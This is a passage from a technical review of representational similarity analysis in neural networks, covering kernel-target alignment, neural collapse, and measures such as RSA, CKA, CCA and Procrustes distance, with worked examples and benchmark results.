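Overlap between the two theories could have distorted this result. Only 2.4% of pairs were related by task symmetry, while 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, but only 5% of same-action pairs were symmetric. The high similarity of same-action pairs in the PPO network therefore cannot come from task symmetry. The researchers also attribute a slight similarity among same-action pairs in the DQN network to the overlap, but this is less convincing because symmetric pairs are nearly as rare among them as among all pairs. If anything, the overlap should have made the PPO network look partly organised by task symmetry, which the researchers did not find.

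DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data, since DQN reuses old experience and PPO learns from its current behaviour. To separate the effect of data collection from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates future reward like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. In a smaller maze it showed task symmetry, as the DQN network did, which suggests that the learning objective is the cause. The characteristic patterns of DQN and PPO also appeared before performance peaked.

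The contrast was weaker in other tasks. In Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, both algorithms produced similar vectors for states with the same chosen action, but only DQN did so for mirror-image states. In the video game Pong, the similarity between DQN's vectors for mirror-image states was only slightly above the baseline.

To see whether the difference matters for later learning, the researchers trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps and then moved them to another. Training on Space Invaders first raised DQN's score on Breakout, which has the same direction of symmetry, from 4.15 to 5.45, while PPO's went from 5.13 to 5.06. The same training halved DQN's score on Pong, which has a different direction of symmetry, from 11.78 to 5.89. This fits the idea that DQN carries a learned symmetry from game to game, but the evidence is a correlation from three games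 with three runs each. A stronger test would be to train PPO to encode the symmetry and see whether its transfer improves, which the researchers leave to future work.

The researchers also described a simplified maze in text to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 language model. Symmetric positions always lie equally deep in the maze, so a model that tracked only depth would seem to encode the symmetry. The researchers therefore added a third reference for pairs of positions at the same depth. Similarity between symmetric positions clearly exceeded this baseline when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, but not when it listed the connections in random order. Positions with the same best action were similar in every prompt format.

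### Kernel-target alignment

Kernel theory provides the mathematical argument that organising inputs by their answers helps generalisation. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their feature vectors. Kernel methods predict the answer for a new input from the known answers of similar inputs. A layer's dot-product matrix is a kernel matrix whose feature vectors are the activation vectors, so theorems about kernels apply to predictors that take a fixed layer's activations as input.

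Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, consider tasks with two answers, y = 1 and y = −1. Their target kernel is K_Y(x, x′) = yy′, which is 1 for inputs with the same answer and −1 otherwise. The kernel-target alignment of K is

ρ = E[K_c K_Yc] / √(E[K_c²] E[K_Yc²]).

Here E is the average over pairs of inputs drawn from the data distribution, and the subscript c marks a kernel centred by subtracting the mean feature vector. The value lies between 0 and 1, and on a finite sample it equals centred kernel alignment (CKA).

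The guarantee concerns a simple predictor, which answers for x by averaging the answers of all inputs, weighted by their similarity to x:

h*(x) = E_x′[y′K_c(x, x′)] / √E[K_c²].

E_x′ is the average over x′ with x held fixed. The sign of h*(x) is the predicted answer, and the error rate R(h*) is the probability that yh*(x) is negative. Cortes and colleagues prove that

R(h*) ≤ 1 − ρ/Γ, where Γ = max_x √(E_x′[K_c(x, x′)²] / E[K_c²]).

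Γ compares the input that has the strongest similarities to the others with a typical input. It is 1 if all inputs have equally strong similarities to the others and larger otherwise.

When the two answers are equally common, the bound follows because yh*(x) has an average of ρ and never exceeds Γ. If the predictor is right on a fraction q of inputs, the average is at most qΓ, so q is at least ρ/Γ. When one answer is more common, the average is ρ times the variance of y, which weakens the bound by the same factor. This variance is 0.36 for a 90% to 10% split.

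With ρ = 0.9 and Γ = 1.2, the error is at most 25%. With ρ = 0.5, the bound is never below 50%, so it doesn't guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

The theorem shows that a good predictor exists, but not that training will find it. A network's output layer may combine the activations quite differently from h*, and may perform better or worse. The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the distribution used to compute the averages, so high alignment on scenes with five distractors does not guarantee good predictions on scenes with 40.

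Cortes and colleagues found that the alignment of various kernels had a correlation of 0.94 to almost 1 with their accuracy on each of five datasets. Without centring, the correlation on one dataset was −0.45. They tested standard kernels chosen in advance, not layers of trained networks.

### Cumulative power over eigenfunctions

Two tasks with the same alignment can still take different numbers of examples to learn. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore replace the single alignment value with a curve in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020).

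They break the kernel down into eigenfunctions. Each eigenfunction is a pattern of values over the inputs that similarity-weighted averaging changes only by a factor, its eigenvalue. A pattern that separates two large clusters typically has a large eigenvalue, while one that alternates between close neighbours has a small one. Any function that the kernel can learn is a weighted sum of these patterns. Let p_k be the share of the target function's power (its average squared value) that falls on pattern k, with the patterns in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The cumulative power is

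C(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k.

Canatar and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for the expected error of kernel regression. It implies that patterns with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn. If one target has a higher cumulative power than another at every k, then without noise the first target has a lower relative error at every training set size. They call this compatibility between the kernel and the target "task-model alignment".

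The older alignment score, without centring, works out as

A = (η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …) / √(η₁² + η₂² + …),

where η_k is the eigenvalue of pattern k. It depends only on the average eigenvalue, weighted by the target's power. Take a kernel with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1. One target has all its power on the middle pattern, and another has half on the first and half on the third. Both have an alignment of 2/√14, or about 0.53. But the second target is harder, because its slow third pattern costs more than its fast first pattern saves. With two noise-free training examples, the formula gives it about 45% more error, although the formula is strictly a large-sample result. The cumulative curves, (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 1), show that the targets differ. They cross, so deciding which target is easier takes the full formula.

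Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, using a kernel that describes an infinitely wide two-layer network. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for telling 0s from 1s as for telling 8s from 9s. But the cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s, and performance on that task also improved faster with more training examples.

Fixed-kernel theory gives a possible link from architecture to generalisation, because in the infinitely wide networks it covers, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine the kernel before training. This kernel usually compares how the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights, so it isn't a similarity matrix of activations unless only the last layer is trained. The theory doesn't account for how ordinary networks' representations change during training.

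*On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) studies finite training sets, where the patterns become the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. It analyses kernel ridge regression, in which a constant z limits how closely the model fits the data. After training, a fraction z/(d + z) of the target's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue d remains unfitted. With d = 10 and z = 0.1, that is about 1%, whatever the target. If all the eigenvalues far exceed z, the model can therefore fit almost any set of answers, and in that case a low training error is little evidence of good generalisation.

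Performance on new inputs depends on whether the eigenvectors would stay much the same if the training sample changed. The top eigenvectors are usually stable because their eigenvalues are large and well separated, while the lower ones mostly reflect noise. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on test error that shrinks as the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow. The bound depends on an ideal training set that nobody can observe, so it is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting particular errors.

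They illustrated this with 1,000 images of 4s and 9s, replacing the real labels with artificial targets. One target combined the third and fifth eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and the other combined the 100th and 101st. The kernel method fitted both almost perfectly in training. On test images, it stayed accurate for the first target but did poorly on the second.

### Target alignment on training inputs

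Real networks can also become aligned with their targets during training. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and tracked the alignment of its kernel. Alignment levelled off about 50 time units into training, long before the training error began to fall at around 300. This result relied on small starting weights and on inputs rescaled to vary equally in all directions, and the effect was weaker without the rescaling. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) studied networks set up to change their hidden layers strongly, and found that the last layer's kernel also aligned with the task before the error dropped. Those networks saw new examples at every step, so memorising a fixed training set cannot explain the alignment.

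A network trained on a fixed set of inputs may memorise them. If it works like a lookup table and maps each training input to the code of its answer, its similarity matrix on those inputs equals the target matrix, even if the answers are random. We therefore can't infer from this match how the network will represent a new input.

Neural collapse brings ordinary classifiers close to this state on their training data. According to *Position* (2025), the last-layer activation vectors of ResNet18, an image classifier, converge on ten directions when it trains on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found collapse with the same network and dataset on the training images but not on the test images. It concludes that collapse mainly concerns optimisation, not generalisation. The model that Massion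 and colleagues used supports this view. It predicts collapse while ignoring the inputs, so collapse cannot depend on whether the inputs contain anything that generalises.

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, report evidence that classes collapse less tightly when a network memorises wrong labels. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, take the inputs into account and prove that a three-layer network can reach both collapse and vanishing test error if the classes are well separated. But an analysis of shallow networks by Hong and Ling, as described in *CÆNL* (2026), finds that collapse can occur alongside poor generalisation when the signal in the data is weak. Tight clusters on the training inputs are therefore compatible with both good and bad generalisation.

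Held-out inputs rule out memorised answers and also allow the use of an error bound. Cortes and colleagues prove that the alignment on m sampled inputs differs from the true alignment by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, provided the kernel does not depend on the sample. A trained layer's kernel depends on its training inputs, so the bound does not cover alignment measured on them.

A perfect match with the target matrix, even on held-out inputs, can be a drawback if the network must later perform a different task. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* warns that collapse during training can harm many kinds of generalisation. Network 1 gives the cat by day and the cat at night the same activation vector, so no later layer could learn to distinguish them.

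## Measures that compare two similarity matrices

Similarity matrices can have hundreds of thousands of entries, so researchers usually summarise the agreement between two of them as a single number. The three most common measures are the RSA score, linear CKA and the Procrustes distance. They ignore different kinds of change in the activations and weight the rest differently, so researchers using different measures can reach different conclusions about the same layers. The three-input example shows how much the results can differ. Network 1 gives a and b the same activation vector, and Network 2 does the same for b and c.

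### The RSA score

The RSA score is the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two similarity matrices. The researcher lists the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal in the same order for each matrix. If the lists are v and w, with means v̄ and w̄, the Pearson version of the score is

r = Σ(vₖ − v̄)(wₖ − w̄) / √(Σ(vₖ − v̄)² Σ(wₖ − w̄)²).

The Pearson correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1. For Networks 1 and 2 the lists are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each with a mean of 1/3. The products of their deviations from the mean sum to −2/9 + 1/9 − 2/9 = −1/3, and the squared deviations in each list sum to 2/3, so r = (−1/3)/(2/3) = −0.5.

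The diagonal is excluded because its entries in a cosine matrix are 1 for any network. Correlating all nine entries would raise the example's score from −0.5 to 0.1.

The Spearman version, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini used in 2008, replaces each entry with its rank before correlating. In the example it also gives −0.5, because each list has only two distinct values. The Pearson version stays the same if we add a constant to all entries of one matrix or multiply them by a positive constant. The Spearman version stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the entries, such as squaring all the distances, but it ignores the size of the gaps between them. Changes to the activations that leave the similarity function unchanged also leave both versions unchanged, so with cosine similarity, rotating the activations changes neither.

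The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation often matters little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares brain activity during scene perception across people and with vision and language models. Replacing Pearson with Spearman gave nearly the same results, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99 across brain regions.

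### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between two similarity matrices after centring. The linear version uses dot products. Let X and Y hold the activation vectors of two layers as rows, after subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs, and let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first form compares inputs. The second compares units, because XᵀY has one entry for every pair of units, one from each layer. They are equal because both numerators are the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ. The second form also shows that CKA cannot be negative. It ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when K and L are proportional.

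In the example, Network 1's centred vectors are (1/3, −1/3), (1/3, −1/3) and (−2/3, 2/3), and Network 2's are (2/3, −2/3), (−1/3, 1/3) and (−1/3, 1/3). The entries of XᵀY are all 1/3 or −1/3, so its squared norm is 4/9. XᵀX and YᵀY both have norm 4/3, so CKA = (4/9)/(16/9) = 0.25.

There are three ways to group two of three inputs, and Network 1's CKA with networks that group them in these ways is 1, 0.25 and 0.25. A random grouping would therefore score 0.5 on average, so a CKA of 0.25 does not mean that the networks are a quarter alike. The average RSA score for a random grouping would be 0. CKA also tends to be high when there are few inputs relative to the number of units, which needs a separate correction.

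Rotating a layer's activations, shifting them by a constant vector or scaling them all by the same factor does not change CKA, but stretching a single unit does. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicating a unit can also change CKA, because the copies give extra weight to whatever that unit encodes.

The weighting is easiest to see by breaking the matrices into eigenvectors, the patterns over inputs that appeared in the kernel theory above. If K has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and L has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, Kornblith and colleagues show that

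CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² Σⱼ μⱼ²).

In CKA, a pattern shared by two layers counts a hundred times as much as another if it has ten times the variance in both layers. In the study of scene perception, CKA and the Pearson RSA score correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. But CKA gave relatively higher values in one object-selective region and relatively lower ones in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

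### When the RSA score and CKA coincide

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that the two methods give the same number when the matrices contain squared Euclidean distances, their rows and columns are centred, and the comparison is a cosine over all entries.

The squared distance between inputs i and j is Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column, so centring rows and columns removes both and leaves −2 times the centred K. The factor −2 appears in both matrices and cancels in the cosine.

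An ordinary RSA score does not meet these conditions, because Pearson correlation subtracts one overall mean instead of a mean for every row and column. In the example, the squared distances for ab, ac and bc are (0, 2, 2) in Network 1 and (2, 2, 0) in Network 2. Their Pearson correlation is −0.5, their cosine without centring is 0.5, and their cosine after centring the rows and columns is 0.25, the same as CKA.

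A low CKA and a strongly negative RSA score can describe the same pair of layers, and zero means something different on each scale. Suppose one network places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 along a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. CKA is then 0, the uncentred cosine is 1/3 and the Pearson RSA score is −1. Williams uses a similar case to argue that uncentred cosines are inflated, since they cannot fall below 1/3 for three points in a plane. The paper does not settle whether researchers should always centre.

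### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes a weighted sum of the units in each of two layers, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Researchers average the resulting correlations, or their squares, to get a score between 0 and 1. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either layer does not change the score.

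This score stays the same under any invertible linear map of either layer, such as reordering the units or stretching a single one. A good argument for this invariance is that the next layer's weights can undo any such map.

Kornblith and colleagues object that scale affects learning even if the next layer can undo it. Gradient descent learns first from the directions with the most variance, and networks with different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions. CCA gives all directions equal weight, so it discards the eigenvalues that, in kernel theory, determine how many examples are needed to learn a task.

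They also prove that CCA cannot distinguish between wide layers. If two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activation vectors in each are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map turns the first layer's activations into the second's. Any measure that ignores such maps, including CCA, must therefore treat the layers as identical.

The example comes close to this limit. After centring, each network varies along only one direction, and the single canonical correlation is 0.5. If b moves slightly, to (1, 0.01) in Network 1 and to (0.01, 1) in Network 2, both networks vary in two directions, the most that three centred inputs allow. Both canonical correlations are then 1, while CKA stays close to 0.25. Two variants, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, reduce the problem by dropping directions with little variance or giving them less weight.

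### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance between two matrices X and Y is the distance left after the best rotation or reflection of X onto Y. It is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. Researchers usually apply it to activations. If the layers differ in width, they first pad the narrower layer's matrix with zeros.

Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

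because rotation does not change ‖X‖. The best Q therefore makes the trace as large as possible. Write XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values σᵢ. The trace becomes Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is at most the sum of the singular values. Choosing Q = UVᵀ reaches this limit. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, written ‖·‖*, which gives

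A² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*.

For the uncentred activations in the example, ‖X‖² = ‖Y‖² = 3, and XᵀY has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 1.618 and 0.618, so A² = 6 − 4.472 = 1.528 and A ≈ 1.24. Without rotation, the networks differ only in b, by a distance of 1.41. The best rotation turns Network 1 by about 27 degrees, which moves b closer to its position in Network 2 but moves a and c slightly away from theirs.

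The distance is 0 for a perfect match and has no fixed upper limit. Rotating the activations doesn't change it, but shifting or scaling them does, unless the researcher centres the activations and divides each matrix by its norm. In the example, centring lowers the distance to 1.15, and scaling both matrices to norm 1 then lowers it to 1.00. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey of such measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that the distance is a metric, so the distance between two networks never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third. They also show that the scores of random representations rise with the number of units, which makes raw distances from layers of different widths hard to compare.

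### Procrustes distance between similarity matrices

A researcher can also put similarity matrices into the Procrustes formula. The uncentred similarity matrices of Networks 1 and 2, S and T, each have a squared norm of 5, and the nuclear norm of ST is √12 ≈ 3.46. The formula gives A² = 10 − 6.93 = 3.07, so A ≈ 1.75. The Frobenius distance ‖S − T‖ is 2.00, because the matrices differ by 1 in four entries.

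The columns of an activation matrix stand for units, and rotating them removes an arbitrary choice of axes. Computing the dot products has already removed that choice from a similarity matrix, whose columns stand for inputs, so the third column means c in both networks. Rotating the similarity matrix mixes its columns, so "similarity to a" becomes a mixture of similarities to a, b and c. The extra rotation cannot increase the distance, because the minimisation can leave the matrix unrotated, and here it reduces the distance from 2.00 to 1.75.

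If two similarity matrices S and T are positive semidefinite, meaning that they have no negative eigenvalues, an orthogonal transformation cannot shrink the distance between them to zero unless they are already equal. Matrices of dot products or cosines always meet this condition. If SQ = T for some orthogonal Q, then T² = TTᵀ = SQQᵀS = S², and so S = T, because a positive semidefinite matrix has only one positive semidefinite square root. A matrix version of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the stronger result that the Procrustes distance is at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the Frobenius distance. The guarantee does not extend to dissimilarity matrices, which have zeros on the diagonal and therefore some negative eigenvalues unless every entry is zero.

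Similarity matrices can also yield the Procrustes distance between the activations. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) connected it to the Bures distance, a measure from quantum information theory:

A² = tr S + tr T − 2 tr((S^½ T S^½)^½),

where the exponent ½ marks the positive semidefinite square root. For the example this gives 1.24 again. The values 1.24 and 1.75 are not on a common scale, since doubling all activations doubles the first and quadruples the second.

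| Measure | Applied to | Value in the example | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA score, Pearson or Spearman | Off-diagonal similarities | −0.5 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear CKA | Centred dot-product matrices | 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
| Canonical correlation | Centred activations | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Uncentred activations | 1.24 | 0 upwards |
| Procrustes distance | Uncentred similarity matrices | 1.75 | 0 upwards |
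| Frobenius distance | Uncentred similarity matrices | 2.00 | 0 upwards |

### Comparing all layers of two networks

Researchers often compute a measure between every layer of one network and every layer of another and display the results as a heat map, with one network's layers along each axis. If the two networks form similar representations in the same order, the brightest cells lie along the diagonal. A large bright block means many successive layers have nearly the same similarity matrix.

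Kornblith and colleagues used such a map within single networks in 2019 to see why extra depth stopped helping. Their image classifier reached 93.9% accuracy with 10 layers and 94.8% with 18, but only 91.3% with 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and found that its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding little.

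The same paper tested the measures by training ten networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, it checked whether the most similar layer of another network was at the same depth. With nine layers to choose from, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
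| CKA without its normalisation | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

This result did much to establish CKA, but it came from small convolutional networks. On ten transformers trained to translate English into German, all the measures did far better than chance. Linear CKA matched 74% to 96% of sublayers correctly, and CCA with squared correlations matched 88% to 95%, depending on where in each sublayer the researchers recorded the activations. Klabunde and colleagues report in their survey that no measure was consistently best across several research groups' layer-matching tests.

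The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be most similar. A measure that passes can distinguish differences in depth from differences due to random starting weights, but it may not distinguish networks that generalise from those that don't.

### Where the measures disagree

The measures can disagree about which of two networks is closer to a target matrix, so a study's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses. In the target matrix for naming animals, ab is 1 and ac and bc are 0. Suppose Network 3 has cosines of 0.1, 0 and 0 for these pairs, and Network 4 has 0.9, 0.2 and 0, with all activation vectors of length 1. Network 3 hardly groups the two cats, yet its RSA score with the target is 1.00, because correlation does not depend on how large the differences are. Network 4 groups them strongly but scores 0.98, because it places c slightly nearer to a than to b. CKA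 reverses the order, with 0.75 for Network 3 and 0.99 for Network 4.

CKA can be very sensitive to a change in a single input's representation. The survey describes an experiment that started with two identical representations and moved one input's activation vector in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. A Spearman RSA score based on distances would be much less sensitive, since with 800 inputs only 799 of the 319,600 distances (0.25%) involve the input that moved.

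A layer can also separate the classes well and still have a low CKA with the target matrix. In *The Confidence Score*, Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026) consider eight inputs in two classes of four, where each class consists of two unrelated pairs. One class might contain two cats by day and two cats at night. A classifier that assigns each input the class of the most similar other input is always right, but CKA with the target matrix is only 0.577. As the number of isolated pairs grows, CKA approaches zero while the classifier remains perfect. CKA penalises the layer for keeping day and night apart, even though the task permits this.

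Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found a similar gap in a trained image classifier. They inserted a linear layer into the network and trained it to lower the CKA between the activations on its two sides while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, CKA averaged about 0.92 when they used such layers to join separately trained networks of a similar design. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components and found that CKA can also stay high when a change harms accuracy.

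*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, a benchmark of 24 measures on 14 architectures that process images, text or graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in the accuracy or individual outputs of networks that differ only in their random seed. Three others use groups of networks whose training differed in a known way, and check whether networks score as more similar within a group than between groups. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

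The table gives results for ResNet18, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model trained here to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The first and last rows are correlations. The other rows measure how well the scores separate the groups, where 1 means perfect separation. The Procrustes distance is the version with centring and scaling to norm 1.

| Test | ResNet18: RSA | ResNet18: CKA | ResNet18: Procrustes | BERT: RSA | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes |
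|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Trained on true or random labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Amount of data augmentation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Distance between layers | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

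The rows on random labels and shortcuts are the most relevant to generalisation. A network trained on random labels can only memorise, and a network that relies on a shortcut (a planted feature that gives away the answer) fails when the shortcut is misleading. All three measures detected the shortcut perfectly in ResNet18 but did poorly in BERT. Only CKA fully separated the ResNet18 networks by how many of their labels were random. For BERT, the Procrustes distance did much better on the random-label test without the scaling to norm 1, scoring 0.86 instead of 0.49, so the overall size of the activations apparently carried the relevant information.

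All of the scores correlated very weakly with differences in accuracy. The networks in that test differed only in their random seed, so their accuracies may have been too close for a strong correlation. Even so, the result gives little reason to use a similarity score to predict performance. All the tests except the last used only the final hidden layer, and the rankings might differ in other layers.

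Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half, while the RSA score did not stand out. Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours two layers share, was the best measure for images.

A claim that one architecture represents a task better than another therefore needs more support than a higher score on one measure. Klabunde and colleagues recommend first deciding which changes to the activations should not matter, then choosing a measure that ignores exactly those changes. Researchers can also check whether the measure detected a comparable difference in a benchmark with the same kind of network. If one architecture has the higher RSA score and the other has the higher CKA score, researchers can inspect the similarity matrices to see why. For example, one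 layer may have the right order of similarities but only faint groups, as Network 3 does.

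## Separating learned structure from architecture, inputs and chance

Two similarity matrices can agree even if neither network has learned anything. This can happen for several reasons, and each needs its own correction. The architectures may arrange inputs alike before training, or the inputs may be so similar that almost any network treats them alike. CKA can also be high merely because the layers have many units and the researcher used few inputs, and picking the highest score from hundreds of layer pairs raises the result further.

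### Subtracting the untrained baseline

Each architecture produces a characteristic similarity matrix even with random weights. For example, a convolutional network that averages each filter's responses over the whole image gives a picture and a slightly shifted copy nearly the same activation vector, whatever its weights. An untrained network can therefore closely match a reference matrix.

To remove this head start, Ito and colleagues measure the distance A between a network's similarity matrix and a reference matrix twice, once with the random starting weights and once after training. The difference is the relative alignment:

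relative alignment = A(untrained) − A(trained).

Relative alignment is positive if training brought the network closer to the reference and negative if training moved it away. Suppose the distance to the reference falls from 10 to 7 in one architecture and from 6 to 5 in another. The second architecture ends up closer to the reference, but training contributed more in the first. Relative alignment is the right measure for studying what training added. It is less suitable for explaining why a trained network generalises, because the network can also use structure that its architecture provided before training.

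Subtraction assumes that the starting bias adds to the learned part. This is doubtful when architectures start at different distances, since one that starts at a distance of 6 can improve by at most 6. It also assumes that the bias persists through training, and there is evidence against this. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the similarity matrices of 162 vision models into dimensions, each a list of weights over images, and measured how well these recur from model to model. Untrained networks compared with these models scored near the bottom of the scale, as random noise did. That comparison pooled many trained models, so it doesn't show how much starting structure an individual network keeps. But Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, found that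 training made image classifiers with the same architecture less alike, which also suggests that the structure they share at the start fades.

Even a real improvement over the baseline may not mean that the network learned the structure in the reference matrix. For example, the target matrix for naming animals gives the two cats a similarity of 1 and the other pairs 0. If all three cosines fall from 0.9 before training to 0.1 afterwards, the Procrustes distance between the network's similarity matrix and the target falls from 1.71 to 1.29, although the network never groups the cats. Training has only spread the activation vectors apart, which reduces the distance because most off-diagonal entries of the target matrix are 0. Inspecting the similarity matrices would reveal this.

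An untrained baseline should differ from the trained network only in what training is meant to change. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each unit's activation and divides the result by a stored standard deviation. These values accumulate during training, so in an untrained network they are still 0 and 1 and the operation does nothing. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) acknowledges this mismatch in its comparison of small image classifiers with human brain scans. With images of 224 pixels, the untrained network (10% accuracy) resembled the primary visual cortex more closely than a trained one (75% accuracy) did. At 32 pixels, the size used in training, the two networks' similarity scores were almost the same (0.045 and 0.046).

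A follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (November 2026), traced the untrained network's lead at V1 to the processing of the brain data. The scans contained a response pattern common to all images, and when it was left in, the matrices mostly reflected how strongly each image activated the system. In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network was never ahead under the standard normalisation. A simple remedy for the batch normalisation problem is to run a sample of inputs through the untrained network and store the resulting means and standard deviations before recording anything.

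Researchers should also report both distances, not just their difference, because a difference can improve for the wrong reason. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained networks on brain recordings with an extra objective that favoured similar representations for different people. The gap between the measured agreement and an estimated ceiling, which reflects how reliable the data are, shrank by 0.057, but only because the ceiling fell by 0.074 while agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

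### Removing similarity that comes from the inputs

If two photographs are nearly identical, almost any network will give them similar activation vectors. A set with many such pairs can therefore make unrelated networks look alike. Cui, Kumar and colleagues showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), using 20 small photographs and the image classifier ResNet18. They produced two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained one. In the first layer, the CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it trained further on a similar set of photographs.

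Their correction estimates how much of a network's similarity matrix K the input matrix K⁰ can account for, and subtracts that part:

K′ = K − αK⁰, where α = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK⁰ᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².

This choice of α minimises the sum of the squared entries of K′. The researcher does the same for the other network and compares the two remainders. CKA needs matrices without negative eigenvalues, so an extra step removes any negative ones and rescales the rest. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72.

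For example, suppose the input similarities for ab, ac and bc are (0, 0, 0.8), because b and c are both dark photographs. One network has similarities of (0.4, 0, 0.8) and another has (0, 0.4, 0.8), so their RSA score is 0.5. Using only these off-diagonal entries, α is 1 for both networks, and subtracting the input similarities leaves (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0). The score drops to −0.5 because the networks group different pairs, apart from the similarity they inherited from the inputs.

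Cui and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of ResNet18's eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA distinguished all 50 trained pairs from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished at most 28%. From the fifth block on, neither distinguished more than 4%. The correction did little to improve predictions of generalisation. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, it raised the correlation between dissimilarity and differences in accuracy on corrupted images from 0.139 to 0.145.

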